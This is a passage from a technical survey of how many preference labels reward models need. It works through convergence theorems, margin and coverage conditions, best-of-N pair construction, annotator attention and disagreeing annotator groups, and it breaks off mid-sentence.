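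This is probably far too pessimistic. Squaring the constant combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope, but the slope is smallest on lopsided pairs, where the noise is also small. In the standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, the information enters only once, so the factor would be 22 even if every pair had a gap of 3.

A more serious limitation is that the average covers only the labelled pairs. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, $z_i$ is zero in the length coordinate, and any weight on length fits the labels equally well. A developer who picks the highest-scoring response from a more varied set may then be relying on a weight that the labels did not determine. Zhu and colleagues construct examples in which this way of choosing has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. They also analyse a pessimistic method,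 which lowers the scores of responses that are poorly represented in the data. If the data cover the relevant responses well enough, its regret falls like $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a result for rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. The order of any two responses in such a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model, so splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs, as OpenAI's researchers did, still leads to the right weights. But $n$ in the error bound is the number of rankings, not pairs, so for 1,000 such rankings $n$ is 1,000 and not 36,000. In large samples, the split method also has a higher variance than maximum likelihood on the whole rankings.

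### Networks on fixed embeddings

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity. They let the reward be any function of smoothness $\beta$ on the $d$-dimensional cube, and fit it with a deep network in which most of the weights are zero. They measure the error by the excess log-loss, with the log of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities capped at a constant $B$ of at least 2. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound is

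$$n^{-(1+a)\beta/((1+a)\beta+d)}.$$

The new quantity $a$, the small-value exponent, lies between 0 and 1 and describes how rare lopsided pairs are. The share of pairs in which one response has a winning probability below $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^a$. With $a = 1$ and a constant of 2, for example, one response can have less than a 1% chance of winning in at most 2% of pairs. With $a = 0$ there is no restriction.

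Lopsided pairs matter because log-loss is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Predicting 0.50 when the truth is 0.51 adds 0.0002 to the loss. Predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 adds 0.0039, about 20 times as much, although the probability is off by 0.01 in both cases. The excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the probabilities if lopsided pairs are rare, but it may be proportional to the error itself if they are common.

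When $a = 1$, the exponent is $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, the same as Stone's. When $a = 0$, it is $\beta/(\beta+d)$, the same as for an arbitrary preference function of $2d$ coordinates, so in the worst case lopsided pairs would cancel the whole benefit of the Bradley-Terry model.

However, the theorem's other assumptions rule out this worst case, because the definition of smoothness that Sun and colleagues use also bounds the reward. If no reward gap exceeds 3, no response has a winning probability below 0.047, and the condition for $a = 1$ holds with a constant of 21. If gaps can reach 10, the constant is about 22,000. So for bounded rewards, lopsided pairs increase the constant but don't change the exponent, although with realistic amounts of data a constant of 22,000 could matter more than the exponent.

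Sun and colleagues explain that their bound contains $d$ and not $2d$ because they apply one scoring network to both responses. The number of essentially different ways to set that network's weights depends on $d$, and this number controls how much the network can overfit. If we instead joined the two embeddings into one long input, we could apply an earlier theorem by Bos and Schmidt-Hieber on classification with networks, but the rate would be for $2d$ coordinates and the network wouldn't score each response separately. Sun and colleagues' theorem confirms, for networks, the reduction from $2d$ to $d$ that we inferred from Stone's interaction theory.

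The theorem is informative about the exponent, but its logarithmic factors make the bound too loose to be useful for any existing dataset. The bound contains a factor of $B L (\log n)^2$, where $L$ is the network's depth and must grow at least as fast as $\log n$. With $a = 1$, $d = 10$, $\beta = 2$, $B = 2$ and the other constants set to one, the bound for 170,000 labels is about 110, even though the capped loss can't exceed 2. The bound reaches 0.01 at about $10^{27}$ labels, compared with $10^7$ without the logarithms. The theorem also requires training to end close to the lowest loss that any network in the class can reach.

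Converting probabilities to rewards magnifies errors on pairs where one response is strongly preferred, so Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses with similar rewards. Their conversion holds on a large part of the embedding space, but not necessarily all of it.

A lemma in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives a simpler conversion from excess log-loss to average error in the reward gaps. If rewards are bounded, the log-loss is strongly convex in the gaps, meaning that its curvature is always at least some positive constant $\sigma$. The mean squared error of the gaps is then at most $2/\sigma$ times the excess log-loss. For the Bradley-Terry model the curvature is again $p(1-p)$, so the factor is 8 for nearly even pairs and 44 if gaps can reach 3. Combined with the theorem of Sun and colleagues for $a = 1$, the lemma implies that the squared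 error of the gaps also falls at Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the network's scores stay within a fixed range.

### A bound with half of Stone's exponent

Luo and colleagues bound the squared error of the reward directly. In their set-up, a prompt is a point in the $d$-dimensional cube, there is a fixed list of possible responses, and each response has its own smooth reward function of the prompt. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models and also models that allow ties, which matters for datasets like MultiPref. If labellers have compared the responses in a sufficiently connected way, the squared error is at most of order

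$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

apart from a factor of $(\log n)^2$. This exponent is half of Stone's. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$ it is 1/7 instead of 2/7, so a squared error of 0.01 takes $10^{14}$ labels instead of $10^7$.

It would be easy to conclude that comparisons are much less informative than direct measurements, but the difference comes from the proof. Suppose a network can approximate the true reward to within $\varepsilon$. Doing so for an arbitrary smooth function takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ adjustable numbers, which we can call the network's complexity. Two kinds of error then contribute to the excess log-loss:

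- The approximation error comes from the network's inability to match the true reward exactly. Luo and colleagues bound it by a constant times $\varepsilon$, because a small change in the reward changes the loss by at most a proportional amount.
- The stochastic error comes from having a finite number of labels. They bound it by the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average loss on the data and the expected loss on new data. This is of order $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$.

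Both bounds are valid, but each is about the square root of what a finer argument gives. The expected log-loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error $\varepsilon$ in the reward raises the loss only roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If the true reward gap is 1 and the network's is 0.9, the expected loss rises by 0.001, whereas the bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ allows a rise of up to 0.1.

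To bound the stochastic error, we only need to know how much each network's loss differs from the loss of the true reward on the same labels, and much of the noise cancels from that difference. On 10,000 labels for pairs with a gap of 1, the average loss of the true reward varies by about 0.0044 from one dataset to another. The difference between its loss and that of a model that predicts a gap of 1.1 varies by only 0.00044. The closer two models are, the more noise cancels. When we use this fact, the bound on the stochastic error falls from $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$ to about $\text{complexity}/n$.

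Both arguments lead to the same choice of network, with $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The coarse one balances $\varepsilon$ against $\sqrt{\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}/n}$, and the fine one balances $\varepsilon^2$ against $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}/n$. But the coarse argument gives an excess loss of order $\varepsilon$, while the fine one gives order $\varepsilon^2$. Luo and colleagues use the curvature of the loss in their last step to convert excess loss into squared reward error, after the square root has already entered the bound.

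The theorem is an upper bound, so it guarantees that the error falls at least this fast. The same network may learn faster, since there is no matching lower bound. A useful feature of the theorem is its explicit dependence on the dimension $d$, through a factor of $(\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1)^4 d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}$ in the constant. This factor is polynomial in $d$, whereas constants in such theorems can grow exponentially. The factor is still 81,000 for $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$.

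The networks are unlike any that developers use. With these values and 170,000 labels, the formulas for the network's size give about 128,000 layers with a million units each. The network in the theorem of Sun and colleagues, with the theorem's constants set to one, would have about 65,000 nonzero weights.

### The full exponent for comparisons

The stronger result came a year later, from an overlapping group of researchers. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study objects that meet in repeated comparisons, such as tennis players. An object's score in a given comparison is its own fixed utility plus a smooth function $f$ of $d$ features, such as the player's age and the court surface. They estimate the utilities and a network for $f$ together. With $q$ objects and $n$ comparisons, the squared error of $f$ is at most of order

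$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \frac{q}{n},$$

multiplied by $(\log n)^4$. The first term has Stone's full exponent. The proof begins by showing that the fitted utilities stay within a bounded distance of the true ones, and then approximates the log-likelihood near the truth by its curvature, which avoids the loss of a square root.

The second term comes from learning the utilities. If we gave each response in a preference dataset its own utility, $q$ would be twice $n$ and this term would never shrink. If we set all the utilities to zero, $f$ would be an ordinary reward function. The theorem doesn't treat that case separately, but having fewer unknowns should only make learning easier. The theorem also assumes that the features of the two items in a comparison are independent, which isn't true of two responses to the same prompt.

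The same paper applies the method to 21,385 professional tennis matches between 389 players, with 66 features. With $\beta = 2$ and constants of one, the first term is 0.57 and the second is 0.02, so nearly all of the predicted error comes from $f$. A squared error of 0.57 would make the estimate of $f$ almost useless, but the full model correctly predicted the winners of 64.6% of later matches, compared with 60.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with utilities alone. As with reward models, the true function seems to be much easier to learn than the hardest one in its smoothness class.

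The next table compares the theorems for $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, with all constants and logarithmic factors set to one. The exponents are more meaningful than the label counts, because a constant of one means something different for each measure of error.

| Theorem | Assumed reward | Error | Exponent | Labels for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear | Squared error of gaps on labelled pairs | 1 | 1,300 |
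| Sun and colleagues, $a = 1$ | Smooth | Capped excess log-loss | 2/7 | $10^7$ |
| Sun and colleagues, $a = 0$ | Smooth | Capped excess log-loss | 1/6 | $10^{12}$ |
| Luo and colleagues (2025) | Smooth | Squared reward error | 1/7 | $10^{14}$ |
| *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* | Smooth, plus a utility for each object | Squared error of $f$, if $q/n$ is negligible | 2/7 | $10^7$ |

Judging by the theorems alone, a developer could learn only the linear one of these rewards to this accuracy from an existing dataset. Additive and compositional rewards would fall between 1,300 and $10^7$ labels.

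### Are there theorems for additive or compositional rewards?

None of these papers proves a rate for an additive or compositional reward learned from preference labels. There seems to be no published theorem that does, though existing ones come close. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* mentions additive networks only as a possible extension that would make the model easier to interpret.

Stone's 1986 theorem on yes-or-no outcomes nearly suffices when the reward is additive. The log-odds are then additive in $2d$ coordinates, and if the two responses in each pair are independent, the theorem gives a squared error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ for fixed $d$. The fit estimates each coordinate's term twice, once from the first response and once, with the opposite sign, from the second. Averaging the two estimates gives a single reward function.

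In the compositional case, we could feed both embeddings into one network. The subtraction $r(u) - r(v)$ is then one more component, with two inputs and unlimited smoothness, so it doesn't slow the rate. Tang's theorem for compositional functions covers log-loss with bounded scores, and would give the compositional rate for the winning probability. We could then recover a reward for one response by averaging its predicted log-odds against many opponents. But developers don't train reward models this way, so a more useful theorem would cover one scoring network applied to both responses.

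The proof by Sun and colleagues suggests how to get a convergence rate for compositional rewards. It uses a general inequality to combine a bound on how well a sparse network can approximate a smooth function with a bound on the number of essentially different networks. Only the approximation bound assumes that the reward is an arbitrary smooth function of $d$ coordinates. If we replaced that bound with Schmidt-Hieber's construction for compositional functions, the number of inputs per component, $K$, should take the place of $d$ in the exponent. With $\beta = 2$ and $a = 1$, the exponent would be 2/3 for components with two inputs and 4/5 for an additive reward. This is only a sketch, and a proof would have to show that the small-value condition still works with the new approximation.

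A more general route starts from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Zhan and colleagues, which covers any class of rewards. They measure the size of a class by its bracketing number, $N(\varepsilon)$. This is the number of pairs of functions, one lying above the other by at most about $\varepsilon$, that we need in order to enclose every preference probability in the class. For linear rewards, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Up to constants, their bound on the squared error of the probabilities is

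$$\frac{\log N(1/n)}{n}.$$

This bound is roughly $d \log n / n$ for linear rewards, which is nearly optimal. For an additive reward with a fixed number of coordinates and $\beta = 2$, $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, so the bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$. This is already an additive rate for preference labels, though nobody seems to have stated it. It is slower than Stone's $n^{-4/5}$ because brackets of width $1/n$ are much finer than necessary. For components with two inputs, $\log N(1/n)$ grows as fast as $n$, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. Choosing the width by Yang and Barron's rule, $n\varepsilon^2 = \log N(\varepsilon)$, would give the right exponents in both cases, but that requires a more careful proof.

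The size of the class also limits how fast any method can learn from preferences. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* restates a lower bound by Zhao and colleagues (2024) for RLHF training with a penalty for straying from the original model. Let $\mu$ be the regret we are willing to accept, $1/\eta$ the strength of the penalty, and $M(\mu)$ the number of reward functions needed to have one within $\mu$ of every function in the class. There are problems for which every method needs at least a constant times

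$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta \log M(\mu)}{\mu},\; \frac{\log M(\mu)}{\mu^2}\right\}$$

labels. With $\mu = 0.001$ and $\eta = 10$, this is $10^4 \log M(\mu)$, a hundred times less than the second expression alone would give. A strong penalty makes the problem easier because small errors in the reward then change the trained model only slightly. In either case, a smaller class of rewards reduces the number of labels only through the logarithm of its size, as in ordinary regression.

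The hardest part of a useful theorem would probably be its assumptions about the data. Stone's conditions ensure that we can distinguish an additive model's terms when we observe single responses. With comparisons, we have to distinguish them using only the differences between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose accuracy and clarity vary separately from prompt to prompt, but whenever one response to a prompt is more accurate than another, it is clearer by the same amount. The two properties may be almost uncorrelated across the whole dataset, but the rewards $2a$, $2c$ and $a + c$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is clarity, all give the same gap within each labelled pair. We therefore can't learn which reward people use from any number of these labels.

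A theorem for real embeddings would also have to show how the error depends on $d$. Stone's 1986 result treats $d$ as fixed, and the explicit bounds of Raskutti and colleagues and of Ferrere and colleagues apply to direct measurements, not comparisons.

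## How margins, coverage and attention change the value of a comparison

Stone's theorems assume that every observation has a similar amount of noise and that the observations spread over the whole region, which makes labels roughly interchangeable. Comparisons satisfy neither condition. A label on two nearly equal responses carries different information from a label on a good response and a terrible one. Thousands of labels on the same few responses leave the others unscored, and an annotator who skims may miss the difference that matters. Two datasets of the same size can therefore produce very different reward models.

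### When the best response is clearly best

A reward model can have inaccurate scores and still pick the right response. If the best response leads by 1, no error smaller than 1 in the learned gap changes the choice. The margin is how far the probability of preferring the better response lies from one half, and Luo and colleagues prove that regret falls faster when small margins are rare. Their condition compares the best response to a prompt with any alternative. For every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts with a margin of at most $t$ must be no larger than

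$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties. Suppose the best response's winning probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The margin is then at most 0.05 on 10% of prompts, and the condition holds with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $c = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the power of $t$ is 9, so near-ties almost never occur.

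Let $E$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward. Luo and colleagues show that regret is at most a constant times

$$E^{1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

compared with $E^{1/3}$ when near-ties can be common. The proof splits the prompts at a threshold $\eta$. Where the best response leads by at most $\eta$, a wrong choice costs little and such prompts are rare, so the total cost is about $\eta^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Everywhere else, a wrong choice requires a reward error of order $\eta$, which can happen on a share of prompts no larger than about $E/\eta^2$. Choosing $\eta$ to make the two terms equal gives the theorem.

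With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, their bound on $E$ falls like $n^{-1/7}$. Without a margin condition, the regret bound falls like $n^{-1/21}$, so halving it takes $2^{21}$, or about 2 million, times as many labels. That factor falls toward 128 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a margin, because the proof assigns the largest possible loss to every mistake on a clear prompt. If a wrong choice loses $g$, the learned gap must be off by some $e \ge g$, so the loss is at most $e^2/g$, which is at most $e^2/\eta$ when $g$ exceeds $\eta$. Using this in the proof replaces $E/\eta^2$ with $E/\eta$ and improves the power to $1/(2-\alpha)$. Without a margin the power is then 1/2, as in the earlier bound based on the definition of regret. The table shows how many times more labels are needed to halve the bound, first with Luo and colleagues' error rate and then with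 Stone's full rate of $n^{-2/7}$.

| Margin | Published bound | Sharper conversion | Sharper conversion, Stone's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0$) | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 128 |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | 16,384 | 1,448 | 38 |
| $\alpha$ near 1 | 128 | 128 | 11 |

A clear margin still helps in the last column, but by a factor of 11 and not 16,000.

A model can have low regret and still pick the wrong response on some prompts, because guessing between two nearly equal responses is wrong half the time but adds almost no regret. Luo and colleagues also bound the share of prompts on which the model picks the wrong one. This bound falls like $E^{\alpha/(3-2\alpha)}$, so the power is only 1/4 when $\alpha = 1/2$, and there is no guarantee near $\alpha = 0$.

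The margin condition describes people's preferences on the prompts where the developer uses the model. A developer can't create a margin by deleting close pairs from the training set, because near-ties will still occur in use. Luo and colleagues present the condition as a mark of high-quality data. In a simulation, they replaced the winning probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of corrupted pairs, which is good evidence that ambiguous labels do harm. But the true reward was the same throughout, so the experiment didn't vary the margin in their theorem.

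### Close pairs and clear pairs

Which pairs to label depends on what the developer wants to learn. The table shows how many labels a single pair needs to estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1, and how many it needs for a majority vote to pick the better response 95% of the time.

| True gap | Labels to measure the gap | Labels to find the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | about 1,080 |
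| 1 | 509 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1 |

Close pairs are the cheapest to measure and by far the most expensive to rank. Clear pairs are the reverse.

Sun and colleagues recommend close pairs for learning the sizes of reward gaps, but they also make a case for clear pairs, because annotators label them correctly more often. If the rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of 2, they label 77.8% correctly.

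Sun and colleagues also prove that pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap and, under mild conditions, raises the share of correct labels. Such pairs would also help fix the zero point between prompts, which labels within one prompt can't do. But the result assumes that annotators are equally good at both kinds of comparison, and comparing a good poem with a good proof may be much harder than comparing two poems.

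These results serve different goals. The advice to use close pairs is for a developer who needs accurate gap sizes, as in RLHF with a penalty for straying from the original model. The cross-prompt theorem is about getting the order right, and Luo and colleagues' theorem is about the reward lost when picking one response. For picking one response, the 1,080 labels in the table would mostly be wasted, because choosing the wrong one from that pair loses only 0.1 of reward.

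The share of correct labels is also a poor measure of a dataset's value. Labels on pairs with a reward gap of 5 are 99.3% correct, yet they may be useless for choosing among several good drafts. Gaps between about 1 and 3 are a reasonable compromise, but a developer needs rough estimates of the rewards to find such pairs.

### Coverage and the comparison graph

Coverage is how well the compared pairs connect and represent the responses on which the developer will use the reward model. For a fixed list of responses, we can draw each response as a point and join two points if someone has compared them, with a weight equal to that pair's share of the labels. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with minus these weights off the diagonal and, on the diagonal, the share of labels that involve each response. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the largest number for which

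$$\text{mean squared gap error on labelled pairs} \;\ge\; \lambda_2 \times \text{sum of squared score errors},$$

whatever the errors are, provided they add up to zero. If $\lambda_2$ is small, the scores can be far off even though the gaps on labelled pairs are nearly right. Luo and colleagues' bound on the squared reward error is proportional to $1/\lambda_2$.

They give an example with four responses, A, B, C and D. Of 1,001 labels, 500 compare A with B, 500 compare B with C, and one compares C with D. If D's score is 4 too high relative to the others, the error affects only one label. The centred score errors are $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and 3, with a sum of squares of 12, while the mean squared gap error is $16/1001$, or about 0.016. The ratio, and therefore $1/\lambda_2$, is about 750. (Luo and colleagues give roughly twice this, but agree that it grows in proportion to $n$.) Spreading the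 same labels evenly over all six pairs would reduce the ratio to 1.5.

Testing on fresh pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because D would appear in only one pair in 1,001. Maximum likelihood makes the problem worse, because with a single C–D label, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gap grows in the direction of that label, until the gap reaches the model's limit.

The shape of the comparison graph matters more as the number of responses grows. With 100 responses, $1/\lambda_2$ is about 50 if the labels cover all pairs equally, and 99 if they compare one reference response with each of the others. If the responses form a chain in which each is compared only with its neighbours, $1/\lambda_2$ is about 100,000, because small errors add up along the chain.

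A real preference dataset fails this test. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the graph consists mostly of separate pairs and $\lambda_2$ is zero. Only the shared reward function connects these pairs, so we need a measure of coverage that takes that function into account.

### Connectivity for reward functions

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define such a measure. Take two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could represent. Their connectivity is

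$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \min_{f,\,g} \frac{\text{mean squared difference between their gaps on labelled pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}.$$

It is small when two functions nearly agree on the labelled pairs but differ on the responses the developer cares about. If every response has its own score and all $m$ responses are equally likely in the test, it equals $m\lambda_2$, which is about 0.005 for the 1,001 labels above and 2.7 for the even design. In the earlier example of a linear reward whose labelled pairs never differ in length, it is zero if the test responses differ in length.

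Connectivity is a minimum over all the functions in the class, so restricting the class can't lower it. An additive model therefore has at least as much connectivity as an unrestricted one on the same data. Stone's rates don't reflect this benefit because his density condition already guarantees coverage.

Pukdee and colleagues combine connectivity with the true reward gaps. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly is therefore at least

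$$\text{share of pairs with a gap of at least } k \;-\; \frac{\text{mean squared gap error on test pairs}}{k^2}.$$

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.01. At most 4% of pairs can have an error above 0.5, so the model ranks at least 86% correctly. Their theorem bounds the squared error by a complexity term divided by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. For a simple class of rewards, the complexity term falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of labels needed is proportional to

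$$\frac{1}{k^4\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}^2}.$$

Halving the connectivity quadruples the number of labels required, and halving the gaps multiplies it by sixteen. The proof bounds the stochastic error coarsely, as described in the previous section, and a finer argument should reduce these factors to two and four.

Their simulations use 16 items and a reward computed by a small neural network. In one, they replaced the rewards with evenly spaced ranks, which keeps the order but widens the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose, mostly on the closest pairs and when labels were few. In another, they changed how often the rejected response was very bad or very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity went with low accuracy. But high connectivity alone wasn't enough for accuracy to be high, because raising it helped only when the reward gaps were already large.

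They also trained linear score heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using frozen embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and another reward model labeled them.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
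| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety have low connectivity to the test pairs and low accuracy, as the theory predicts. SHP does better than both with smaller gaps. Still, four datasets are weak evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's dataset but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because its training and test pairs come from the same source.

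### Best-of-N data

Developers often build pairs by drawing $N$ responses to a prompt and recording the best as the winner. The loser is either a random response from the rest or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response.

The answer is simplest if the loser is a separate random draw. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as the best of $N$ than as an ordinary draw. When there are many possible responses, each of them rare, this is

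$$(N-1)\log F + \text{constant},$$

where $F$ is the share of responses that are no better. The order is correct, but the sizes of the gaps have little to do with how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. A response at the 90th percentile leads the median one by 0.59 if $N = 2$ and by 8.8 if $N = 16$, even if their true rewards barely differ. A developer who uses these scores in RLHF would have to readjust the penalty every time $N$ changed.

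When the loser comes from the same $N$ candidates, the better response always wins, which violates Stone's condition that the noise variance stay above a positive constant. Multiplying all the scores of a correct ranking by ten lowers the log-loss, so there is no best fit unless something limits the size of the scores. With such a limit, the fit approaches the one for separate draws as $N$ grows.

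Larger $N$ widens the gaps and narrows the coverage. If the loser is a random candidate, both responses in a pair come from the worse half only when all $N$ candidates do. Out of 170,000 pairs, this happens in a quarter (42,500) for $N = 2$ and one in 256 (about 660) for $N = 8$, so a large $N$ leaves little data on how bad responses compare with each other. The paper proves that the gaps grow in proportion to $N$, while its bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially.

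In its simulations, large $N$ was better with few labels, but from 8,192 labels onwards $N = 2$ was at least as good, and at 131,072 labels it beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a published reward model standing in for the true reward, small $N$ never did better than large $N$, and 2,048 labels with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$.

The paper concludes that developers should use a large $N$ when labels are scarce, but this depends on how much work each label takes. Finding the best of $N$ in a knockout tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons. The paper's figure of about $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. With $N = 16$, the 2,048 labels would need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N = 2$. Large $N$ saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 responses almost as easily as the better of two, which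 is plausible for images and much less so for long answers.

A developer can also change which responses go into the pool. The gap between two responses grows faster with $N$ when more of the pool lies between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, and adding high-scoring ones hurt it. Mediocre responses help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

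### Labels from inattentive annotators

So far an even split between two responses has meant that their rewards are close. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it may also mean that annotators didn't notice the difference. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

$$b + w\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap that a careful reader would see, $w$ is the attention that the comparison receives, and $b$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the response shown first. The Bradley-Terry model is the case $b = 0$ and $w = 1$.

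Suppose one of two fluent answers contains a serious error, so the true gap is 3. With full attention, 95% of annotators would choose the sound answer. With attention $w = 0.1$, the log-odds fall to 0.3 and only 57% would. A pair with a true gap of 0.3 and full attention would give the same 57%. More labels would make that estimate more precise but could not distinguish the two cases, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.3 in both.

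Inattentive labels carry little information about $\Delta$, even if we know how much attention annotators pay. The Fisher information about $\Delta$ in one label is $w^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first response. At the same $p$, a label with $w = 0.1$ carries a hundredth of the information of a careful one. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which response is better. With a true gap of 3 and a 5% chance of error, one label may be enough at full attention. The minimum rises to 37 labels at $w = 0.1$ and about 3,600 at $w = 0.01$, and no number is enough at $w = 0$.

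Because information grows with the square of attention, doubling attention increases information as much as quadrupling the number of labels. Paying annotators to spend twice as long on each comparison would be worth the money if it doubled $w$, but Xing doesn't measure how attention responds to time or pay.

If labelers paid the same attention to every pair, their level of attention would change only the scale of the learned reward, not the ranking. Their attention is more likely to be low where errors are subtle, and then the learned ranking can be wrong too.

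Response times might help distinguish a near-tie from a difference the annotator missed. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the true gap on the log-odds varied by a factor of six between people, so the information per label at the same $p$ varied by a factor of up to 36. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The labels gave almost no information about the size of the gap, but the times gave some. However, people can see everything relevant by looking at the bars, whereas an annotator who overlooks a flaw in a long answer might decide just as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference.

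### Dependent labels, chosen pairs and new responses

Stone assumes that observations are independent, but labels from the same annotator are correlated because one person's tastes affect all of them. If each annotator supplies $m$ labels and any two of those have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average rises by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. If 100 annotators supply 1,700 labels each and the correlation is only 0.01, the factor is about 18. For measuring something like the average taste for long answers, the 170,000 labels are then worth about 9,400 independent ones. The loss is smaller for features on which annotators' tastes don't differ. A bias that all the annotators share is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it.

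Dependence within a pair is a separate problem. In best-of-N data, the winner and loser come from the same set of candidates, so some combinations never occur. Labels on different prompts are still independent, but the missing combinations violate Stone's condition that the density be positive everywhere.

In adaptive choice, we use earlier labels to choose the next pair, which breaks the assumption that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This can greatly improve coverage. In the four-response example, any sensible rule would switch from comparing A with B to comparing C with D. But adaptive choice can't improve Stone's exponent for an arbitrary smooth reward, because such a reward may have a bump in any cell, and the average number of labels per cell is the same wherever we place the $n$ labels.

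Xing proves a lower bound on the number of labels that holds however the pairs are chosen, even adaptively. Suppose the true reward is one of $2^{100}$ candidates, for example because each of 100 cells may or may not contain a bump, and any two candidates differ by at most 0.1 in the log-odds of any comparison. Identifying the right one with probability one half then takes at least 27,000 labels. If annotators are a tenth as attentive, the minimum is 2.7 million.

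An adaptive rule for choosing pairs can also waste labels when annotators pay little attention. Such rules often select the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, where a Bradley-Terry label carries the most information about the reward gap. If those pairs are close to even because annotators are guessing, the rule will keep selecting pairs whose labels carry no information about the gap.

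Stone's theorems guarantee accuracy in a region that the labels cover, but a language model trained against the reward may produce responses outside it. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is 0.01 over the labelled distribution, and an unusual style makes up 0.1% of that distribution. The mean squared error on that style could be as high as 10 with the overall average still at 0.01. If training then makes half of all responses use that style, the overall average could rise to 5.

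How far a reward model can safely go beyond its data depends on the form of the true reward. If the reward is additive, the labelled examples have to cover the range of each coordinate and vary enough to separate the terms, but they don't have to cover every combination, so the model can score new combinations of familiar values. Its scores for values outside the labelled range are still guesses unless the shape of the terms is known. If the reward isn't additive, the model is most likely to fail on new combinations. For example, it may overrate an accurate answer to the wrong question.

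## When no single reward function fits the labels

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists and asked how quickly the fitted reward approaches it. This assumption can fail when annotators have different values. Even if each annotator has a consistent reward, the pooled labels may not match any single reward function. The fit then has a minimum error that neither more labels nor a more flexible reward function can reduce.

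### A cycle from three consistent groups

Suppose the annotators form three equal groups, which rank the responses A, B and C as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A randomly chosen annotator therefore holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

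A probability of 2/3 has log-odds of $\log 2$, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. Under the Bradley-Terry model they would have to add up to

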